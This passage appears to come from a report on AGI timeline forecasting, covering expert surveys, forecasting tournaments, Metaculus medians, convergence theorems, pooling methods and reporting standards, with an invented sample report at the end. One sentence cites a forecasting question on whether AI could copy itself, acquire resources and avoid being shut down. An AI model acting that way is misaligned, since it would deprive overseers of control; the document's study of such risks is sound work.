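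Each respondent gave three points on a cumulative curve, such as 10% within 10 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 60. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's points, which is a curve with two adjustable parameters that starts at zero and has a long right tail. They then averaged everyone's curves and used the date when the average crosses 50% as the headline result. Because a gamma distribution always climbs to 100%, the method cannot represent a chance that the event never happens. It also assigns a median to someone who gives only a 30% chance within 50 years, although they never stated one.

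The 95% confidence band around the average curve was narrower in 2023 than in the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents. Grace and colleagues warn that this narrowing is not convergence. The band shows how precisely they know the average opinion, and the 2023 sample was almost four times as large, which should roughly halve the band's width even if respondents disagreed as much as before.

The wording of the question greatly affected the forecasts. The median was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines that can do the same for every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second should follow the first almost immediately. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that people asked about occupations first had to date the automation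 of four particular jobs, including surgeon, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Considering the hardest cases first could easily make full automation seem more remote.

The answer format also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. Both formats describe the same probability curve, but the median wait for machines that do every task was 34 years in the first group and 17 in the second.

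By comparison, the combined median for that milestone moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047. The shift is probably real, because even the 34-year answer was shorter than the combined 2022 median of 37 years. However, different wording in two surveys could produce a change of that size even if nobody had changed their mind.

The respondents often expected near-term milestones later than they arrived. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that in 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027. In 2023 they said 2025, though AI could arguably do it already. They also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems, but OpenAI's models were producing groundbreaking mathematics by 2026.

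In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. Repeated surveys are also limited as evidence about convergence, because they compare the averages of different samples. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) was apparently the first on AI progress to survey earlier respondents again, a method that shows whether the same people have changed their minds.

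### What months of argument changed

The Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, tested whether discussion leads forecasters to agree. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Participants forecast alone, then worked in teams. The tournament rewarded accuracy and explanations that persuaded others.

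The participants exchanged millions of words but barely converged. They disagreed most about AI. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The superforecasters gave about a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that AGI exists.

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions have since resolved. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which showed that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did, and that result alone favours the experts by a factor of almost four. But across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and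 short-term accuracy had little relation to people's estimates of long-term risk.

Newer scorecards are similarly mixed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. Forecasters can agree on next year's benchmark scores while disagreeing about how much those scores matter for real work.

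The institute then looked for the source of the disagreement. In 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI risk and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks searching for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring their views closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The best question they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap.

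An invented example shows why even the answer to a relevant question may do little to narrow a disagreement. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 25% and would move to 34% after a "yes" and 19% after a "no", while a sceptic at 0.1% would move to 0.55% or 0.05%. Both responses are sensible given where each person started. A "no" narrows the gap from about 25 percentage points to 19, but a "yes" widens it to more than 33, because the sceptic's estimate rises by less than half a point.

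Timing explained part of the disagreement. Both groups thought that AI would probably surpass people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of very bad outcomes, their median risk estimates were about 40% and 30%, much closer than their estimates for this century.

### A panel that answers every month

The institute's current project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), began in June 2025 and follows the same people over time. The panel started with 339 experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. About half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

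The eighth survey, in April and May 2026, covered timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI for this survey as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

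The 2050 figure is easy to misread, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including it, the experts' answers imply a chance of about 40% by 2050, and the curve crosses 50% at around 2057. (This treats the medians of separate answers as though one person had given them all.)

The experts' nearer forecasts are hard to reconcile with one another. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That implies a doubling about every seven months, which would bring the horizon to eight hours in autumn 2027, but their median forecast for eight hours was 2030. They may have expected growth to slow sharply, or answered each question without checking it against the other. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview,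 already close to the median forecast for the end of 2026.

Forecasts in an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, were further off. The median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, although the problems change each quarter and later sets may be harder.

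The best evidence on convergence comes from a question the panel answered twice, nine months apart. It used a ten-point scale of technological importance devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average for AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them fell from 0.36 to 0.17. The gap between experts and the public grew, because the public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The averages hide larger individual changes in both directions, as 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

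In the next two surveys, many questions were conditional on whether AI progress by 2030 is slow or rapid, which helps separate disagreement about timelines from disagreement about consequences. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. If two people accepted both numbers and treated slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities, but one gave rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 60%, their overall risk estimates would be 2.8% and 6.8%, entirely because their timelines differ.

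The latest of these surveys, from June and July 2026, covered the benefits of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 85 in 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid.

Wording has also caused problems for the panel. In one early question, panellists estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a slow, moderate or rapid scenario. The institute reported the average answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that the two are different quantities. A panellist certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of a divided panel to call it rapid. The criticism is correct, and the institute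 changed its report.

The same critique includes a more extreme case. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The way a question is asked probably affects experts less, but the AI researchers' answers of 17 and 34 years show that it does affect them.

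### How the Metaculus medians moved

Anyone can post a forecast on Metaculus and revise it later. The site's best-known AI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, answer exam questions across many fields, solve programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car. As the Longterm Wiki notes, a system that passes all four tests might still be unable to replace human workers. A system that can replace most office workers might also fail the model car test because it has no robot.

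Saved copies of the page show the community's median and, in most cases, the range that holds the middle half of its probability.

| Copy | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| August 2025 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | |
| Mid-2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The median forecast moved three years later over one year, then moved most of the way back within months. The range was narrower in mid-2026 than in either earlier copy that shows a range, so the community had become more confident, at least for a while. The number of forecasters also grew from about 1,500 to 1,900 over the period, and newcomers can move the median even if nobody else changes their forecast.

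Forecasts on an easier question, about "weakly general" AI, have swung more widely. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported in 2023 that the Metaculus median had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. That date passed, and by mid-2026 the median was September 2027. One requirement is that the system explore every room of the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the date could depend partly on whether anyone runs the test.

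Metaculus users and respondents to the AI Futures Project's annual forecasting survey choose to take part. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the previous year's respondents gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. That is 17 years earlier than the AI researchers' answer in 2023 and 20 years earlier than the expert panel's in 2026. Differences in definition don't obviously explain the gap, since the Metaculus question requires robotics and the panel's doesn't. People who expect AGI soon are probably more likely to volunteer forecasts about it.

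### When disagreement ought to disappear

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from the same prior, update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's probabilities for an event, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. The theorem doesn't require them to share their evidence.

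Suppose an engineer and an economist both start at even odds that AI will automate coding by 2030. The engineer sees internal data that are four times as likely if it will as if it won't, and announces 80%. The economist sees separate data that are twice as likely if it won't, and announces 33%. Each can work out the strength of the other's private evidence from the announced forecast. Multiplying the odds gives $4\times\tfrac12=2$, so both should move to 67%.

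The tournament's participants exchanged numbers and reasons for months without coming to agree, so at least one condition must have failed. The common prior is the obvious candidate. If the economist had started at odds of 1 to 99, evidence as strong as the engineer's would have raised their probability to only about 4%, and the two could have gone on disagreeing even with complete knowledge of each other's data. Participants may also have doubted that the other side had reasoned well, in which case they could infer little about its evidence from its numbers. Framing effects suggest that another condition failed, because someone whose median depends on how the question is asked doesn't have one definite probability to announce.

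In *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962), David Blackwell and Lester Dubins considered two people whose priors may differ and who update on the same endless stream of observations. They proved that if neither person gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible, each should be certain that their forecasts of everything still to come will grow arbitrarily close.

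The doubling-time example from the start of the report shows how this works. Suppose one forecaster's prior centres on 7 months and another's on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1 month. After both update on the same data, which has a standard error of 0.5 months, their estimates are 0.8 months apart instead of 4.

For timelines, the theorem's weakest assumption is that observations continue forever. It sets no limit on how long agreement takes. In Davidson's framework, two forecasters who start with different probabilities could need centuries of failure to build AGI before their forecasts came close, and AGI could arrive long before then. Forecasters also don't see the same observations, because AI companies keep much of the best evidence private.

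The condition on zero probabilities can fail too. If one forecaster is certain that growth is exponential and another is certain that it is superexponential, no amount of data will make them agree, because neither can accept the other's curve. Assigning the other curve even a 1% probability would solve this in principle. The theorem also concerns only forecasts of things people will observe, so it doesn't cover a quantity that people can't learn from any test score, such as the time horizon an automated coder needs.

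### Shared evidence and copying

When forecasts converge, the forecasters may have learned the same thing or may only have adjusted to each other. If four people have median forecasts of 2028, 2030, 2034 and 2048, and each moves halfway to the group's average of 2035, the range shrinks from 20 years to 10, although nobody has learned anything about AI. The average stays at 2035, whereas new evidence would normally shift it.

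The panel's repeated question gives a rough test of why forecasts converge. Superforecasters raised their forecasts towards the experts', but the experts raised theirs too. If the two groups had merely split the difference, the experts would have lowered their forecasts. The joint rise fits better with shared evidence, probably nine months of rapid progress. The test isn't conclusive, because a whole group deferring to one prominent person would also move the average.

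The Metaculus median is harder to interpret. It moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, as Kokotajlo's did. The forecasters could all have been responding to the same AI releases, but those on Metaculus see the community's current median, and many presumably read the AI Futures Project, so other people's forecasts may also have influenced them.

When forecasters agree because they have seen the same evidence, counting how many agree can overstate the support for their view. After METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026, many people re-examined their timelines at about the same time. Mowshowitz discusses new forecasts from the AI Futures Project and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, among others. In a hypothetical case, such a report is four times as likely if AGI is near, and it moves five readers from 50% to 80%. A sixth person who also started at 50% and treated their opinions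 as five independent pieces of evidence would reach odds of $4^5$, or 1,024 to 1, although the single report only justifies 80%. If METR has overestimated how much of the speed-up AI caused, all five readers share that error.

Deferring to others can be reasonable, since a company's staff, for example, can see unpublished results. But anyone who pools the forecasts afterwards will count some opinions twice, as with Kokotajlo's estimate of how fast uplift grows. Organisers can limit double counting by collecting everyone's first forecast before showing them the others', as the tournament did, and by asking forecasters what they based each later revision on.

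## How to report the disagreement that remains

Forecasters who still disagree after sharing their evidence often publish an average. The average is convenient for anyone who needs one number, but it can be a date that none of the forecasters believes, and it hides how much of the uncertainty comes from their disagreement.

### Separating disagreement from doubt

Suppose one forecaster expects a milestone in 2 years, with a standard deviation of 1, and another expects it in 12 years, with a standard deviation of 6. Mixing their distributions in equal parts gives a mean of 7 years. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, give the variance of such a mixture:

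$$\sigma^2=\sum_i w_i\sigma_i^2+\sum_i w_i(\mu_i-\mu)^2$$

Here $w_i$ is a forecaster's weight, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are that forecaster's mean and standard deviation, and $\mu$ is the pooled mean. The first sum is the forecasters' own uncertainty, which comes to $(1+36)/2=18.5$. The second is their disagreement, $(25+25)/2=25$. Disagreement makes up 57% of the total, 43.5.

Neither forecaster thinks 7 years is about right, but a reader who saw only "7 years, plus or minus 6.6" would probably assume that someone does. If both distributions are normal, the first forecaster gives the period from 4 to 10 years a 2% chance and the second gives it 28%.

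The split also shows that agreement on the mean would narrow the forecast more than measurements that halved both standard deviations would, lowering the variance to 18.5 rather than 29.6.

A distribution with some chance of "never" has no mean or variance, but forecasters can apply the same split to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the milestone arrives by 2030. An event with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. If two forecasters say 10% and 60%, their average forecast is 35%, which has a variance of 0.2275. The variances of the two individual forecasts average 0.165. The remaining 0.0625, or 27% of the total, comes from disagreement between the forecasters.

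### Two ways to average 10% and 60%

The 35% is a linear pool, the ordinary average of the probabilities. A logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\frac{0.6}{0.4}}\approx 0.41$$

That is a probability of about 29%. The methods differ most when someone gives a very low probability. If the first forecaster said 0.1% instead of 10%, the linear pool would fall only to 30%, but the logarithmic pool would fall to 4%. A forecast of zero would make the logarithmic pool zero, whatever the other forecaster said.

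The linear pool is correct if exactly one of the forecasts comes from the right model and the weights are the chances of each model being right. Forecasts based on rival growth curves fit this description well. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends linear pooling with a similar case, in which one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and you don't know which to trust. The linear pool gives 5.5% and the logarithmic pool gives 3.2%.

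Logarithmic pooling is easier to defend when competent forecasters answer the same question from different evidence. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets it as averaging the experts' Bayesian evidence, so an expert with strong grounds for a very low probability has a large effect on the result. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), it typically does better than linear pooling on real-world data. But such comparisons require questions with known answers, and no AGI forecast has a known answer yet.

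Even then, averaging may understate the evidence, because independent evidence adds up. In the earlier example, a logarithmic pool of the engineer's 80% and the economist's 33% gives 59%, but their combined data justified 67%. Adding up shared evidence, however, counts it more than once, and *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* lists such dependence among the main obstacles to combining judgements.

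The two pools also respond differently to news. Suppose the forecasters at 10% and 60% learn something that both consider three times as likely if the milestone arrives by 2030 as if it doesn't. The logarithmic pool gives 55% whether they update before or after pooling. The linear pool gives 53% if they update first and 62% if they pool first. The linear results differ because the news should also shift weight towards the forecaster who expected it more, which doesn't happen if the weights stay equal. Anyone who uses a linear pool for rival models should therefore update the weights too.

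### Pooling whole curves

If forecasters give full distributions, a third option is quantile averaging, which averages dates instead of probabilities. The pooled median is the average of the medians, the pooled 90th percentile is the average of the 90th percentiles, and so on. The table shows all three methods applied to the forecasters who expected 2 and 12 years.

| | Within 4 years | 4 to 10 years | After 10 years |
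|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Second forecaster | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Linear pool | 53% | 15% | 32% |
| Quantile average | 20% | 61% | 20% |
| Logarithmic pool | 89% | 11% | 0% |

Quantile averaging puts most of the probability in the period that both forecasters thought unlikely. The logarithmic pool almost reproduces the first forecast, because it gives more weight to the more confident forecaster. That would be sensible if the confidence were justified, but an overconfident forecaster would get the same extra weight.

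When nobody can check the results against outcomes, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, recommend choosing between linear pooling and quantile averaging based on what the disagreement represents. Quantile averaging suits noisy estimates of a single distribution because it lets the errors cancel, while linear pooling suits forecasts of different possible futures because it keeps those futures distinct. Timeline forecasters who disagree about how growth works are usually describing different possible futures, which favors linear pooling.

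Howerton and colleagues note that a linear pool of well-calibrated forecasts is too wide unless the forecasts are identical. The extra width can help when the forecasts are overconfident. Shandross and colleagues report that linear pools tend to be too wide for short-term epidemic forecasts, but that a trimmed version, which discards outlying values, did best for longer-term COVID-19 projections, where the models were more overconfident. I expect AI timelines to resemble the longer-term projections, so a linear pool seems the better default for a single curve. A linear pool can also include forecasts that give some probability to "never", while quantile averaging can fail because a forecast that gives "never" more than a 10% chance has no 90th percentile to average.

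Sometimes a single curve is unavoidable, such as when the distribution has to go into a larger model with many other uncertain inputs (*Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*). Otherwise, forecasters should publish their separate curves, with any pooled curve beside them. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* points out that the share of experts who hold a view may not match the probability that it is correct.

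Separate curves also show when a decision depends on who is right. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a study of river restoration, suggests analysing the effect of each expert's judgement separately, since large differences may reflect different schools of thought. The first forecaster's curve implies that a five-year training programme would almost certainly finish too late, while the second's gives it an 88% chance of finishing in time, a difference hidden by the pooled figure of 44%.

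### What to publish

Forecasters can borrow reporting standards from other fields. Kruschke (2021), in *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines*, gives a checklist covering the model, the computation, the posterior, any decisions, sensitivity to the priors and the material others need to reproduce the work. Researchers often omit these details. Kruschke cites a review of 99 applied Bayesian articles, of which 57% did not report checking sampler convergence and 88% did not test how the priors affected the results.

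A timeline report should first state a milestone that an outsider could judge and the conditions under which the forecast applies. For some time, readers of the AI Futures Project's forecasts could not tell whether the dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, tell the climate panel's authors to evaluate causes and conditional effects separately. A timeline forecaster can do this by giving both the probability of the condition and the dates that follow if it holds. Sarma and colleagues go further and want forecasts under different policies, because a policymaker who sees a single probability can't tell whether any action would change it.

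The distribution should include the chance of "never" and enough dates to show both tails, which matter most when an early arrival would be harmful. A separate label should describe the quality of the evidence. The IPCC rates evidence as limited, medium or robust, and agreement as low, medium or high. It keeps these ratings separate from likelihood, so a 50% chance doesn't have to imply that the evidence is weak.

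For every important input, the report should show the prior beside the posterior. If the two are nearly the same, readers can see that the data had little effect. Kruschke also asks authors who use an informed prior to show the results under a vague prior or several differently informed ones. It also helps to state the lowest prior that would support a given decision. For example, if the evidence favours early arrival by 4 to 1 and planners will act when the probability of early arrival is at least 50%, those whose prior was at least 20% should act.

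Forecasters should report the full results under each model structure. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every combination of defensible choices and publish all the results. Three growth curves, three priors and two definitions of the milestone make 18 forecasts. If 12 of them give a date before 2030, that doesn't make the probability two thirds, because the combinations aren't equally plausible. The purpose is to show which choices change the date. Forecasters can then list the parameters that drive the spread and how many months each one moves the date.

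Readers also need to see the model's output before and after personal adjustments, as the AI Futures Project already shows for its members. Otherwise they can't tell whether a later date came from the simulation or from the author's distrust of it. The code should be public, and Kruschke recommends testing that it runs on someone else's computer.

A log of revisions should record whether new data, a correction or a change of judgement caused each shift in a forecast. In 2025, such a log would have made it obvious that corrections to the *AI 2027* model moved its dates much more than news about AI did. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that estimates can become anchored to earlier versions and that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that members write down their own assessments before any discussion. The log should include these initial assessments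 too.

Finally, forecasters who disagree should name an observation that would distinguish between their views, and say in advance how each would respond to it. Sarma and colleagues write that AGI forecasting lacks resolved forecasts for measuring calibration, independent replication of influential models, and a systematic comparison of the models' assumptions. They recommend forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away. Questions about these milestones are useful for calibration, but they will distinguish between two long-range views only if those views imply different answers.

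### Objections

A full distribution could give a false impression of precision. The IPCC's rules reserve full distributions for findings in which authors have high or very high confidence, and by that standard hardly anyone should publish one for the arrival of AGI.

A planner who has to act will use some probability distribution over dates, and leaving it unwritten doesn't make it more accurate. The forecaster should present the distribution as a personal judgement, say where the evidence is weak, and round the figures, for example to 40% or "late 2032".

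Many readers will remember only the median, however many caveats surround it, and newspapers have reported timeline forecasts this way. More tables won't prevent this, but forecasters can put a range in the headline and write the sentence they want people to quote. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend stating both the probability that something will happen and the probability that it won't, because framing affects how people interpret a probability. For example, "a 60% chance by 2030, and a 40% chance of later or never" is short enough for a journalist to quote in full.

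A small team may also find this burdensome. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* handles a similar problem by allowing several levels of effort. Formal elicitation of expert judgement takes considerable time and money, semi-formal elicitation is more streamlined, and a "minimal assessment" covers cases that need less. Every level still requires a well-defined question and a review of the evidence. For a two-person forecasting team, the definition, the separate distributions and the revision log would fit on a page. The multiverse takes more work, but trying another growth curve in a working model usually takes little effort compared with building the model.

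### A sample report

Everything in this report is invented, including the forecasters, Mara and Felix, and all the data.

**When will AI maintain a large company's software? (Invented example, 1 January 2027)**

*If no government forces a slowdown before 2031, we think there is about a 60% chance that this happens by the end of 2030, and a 40% chance that it happens later or never. We disagree considerably about the date.*

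| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Milestone | An AI system resolves at least 80% of a large software company's maintenance requests for three months without human help, as judged by an outside auditor. |
| Condition | No government forces a slowdown before 2031. We both give this an 80% chance. A slowdown would halve our probabilities for 2030, so our unconditional figures are about 70% (Mara) and 35% (Felix). |
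| Model | The best system's time horizon is 20 hours. The wait is the time it takes to double to the required length. Our simulated waits have a log-normal spread, with a standard deviation of a factor of 1.8. |
| Doubling time | Prior: 8 months (standard deviation 2). Data: 4.25 months (standard error 1). Posterior: 5 months (standard deviation 0.9). |
| Required horizon | Mara: 320 hours, about two working months, or 4 doublings. Felix: 20,480 hours, about ten working years, or 10 doublings. The posteriors equal the priors because we have no data on this. |
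| Evidence and agreement | Doubling time: medium evidence, high agreement. Required horizon: limited evidence, low agreement. |
| Code | Public, with the data and random seed. |

The probabilities below assume that the condition holds. The model rows use a constant doubling time.

| | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2050 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara, model | 60% | 95% | over 99% | over 99% | not modelled |
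| Mara, adjusted | 50% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 5% |
| Felix, model | 10% | 45% | 90% | over 99% | not modelled |
| Felix, adjusted | 10% | 40% | 65% | 80% | 15% |
| Linear pool of adjusted forecasts | 30% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 10% |

Mara adjusted for slow auditing and for obstacles that the model omits, while Felix adjusted mainly for a shortage of training data on long projects. Our adjusted medians are the end of 2028 and late 2032. Disagreement accounts for 17% of the variance in whether the milestone arrives by the end of 2030.

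The model's median dates depend on how growth continues:

| Each doubling takes | Mara | Felix |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | June 2028 | September 2029 |
| The same time | September 2028 | March 2031 |
| 10% more time than the last | December 2028 | August 2033 |

Our constant-pace dates are 30 months apart because we require different horizons. The choice of growth curve moves Felix's date by up to 47 months and Mara's by 6. Raising the standard deviation of the prior on doubling time from 1 month to 4 moves Felix's date by 17 months and Mara's by 7.

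In January 2028, an auditor will test the best available system on real maintenance requests. All three growth curves put its horizon at roughly 100 to 120 hours by then, so measuring the horizon will do little to separate our views. Mara expects the system to resolve 60% of the requests, and Felix expects 25%. If the system resolves at least half, Felix will lower the required horizon to one working year, which brings the constant-pace date forward by 17 months. If it resolves 30% or less, Mara will raise the requirement to one working year, which delays the date by 13 months.

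**Revisions, with their effect in months**

| Date | Cause | Change | Mara | Felix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 | First version | We recorded our forecasts before discussing them | | |
| 15 November 2026 | New data | Doubling time cut from 6 months to 5 | −3 | −9 |
| 1 December 2026 | Correction | The code had left out one doubling | +5 | +5 |
| 1 January 2027 | Judgement | Felix made a larger allowance for scarce training data | 0 | +6 |
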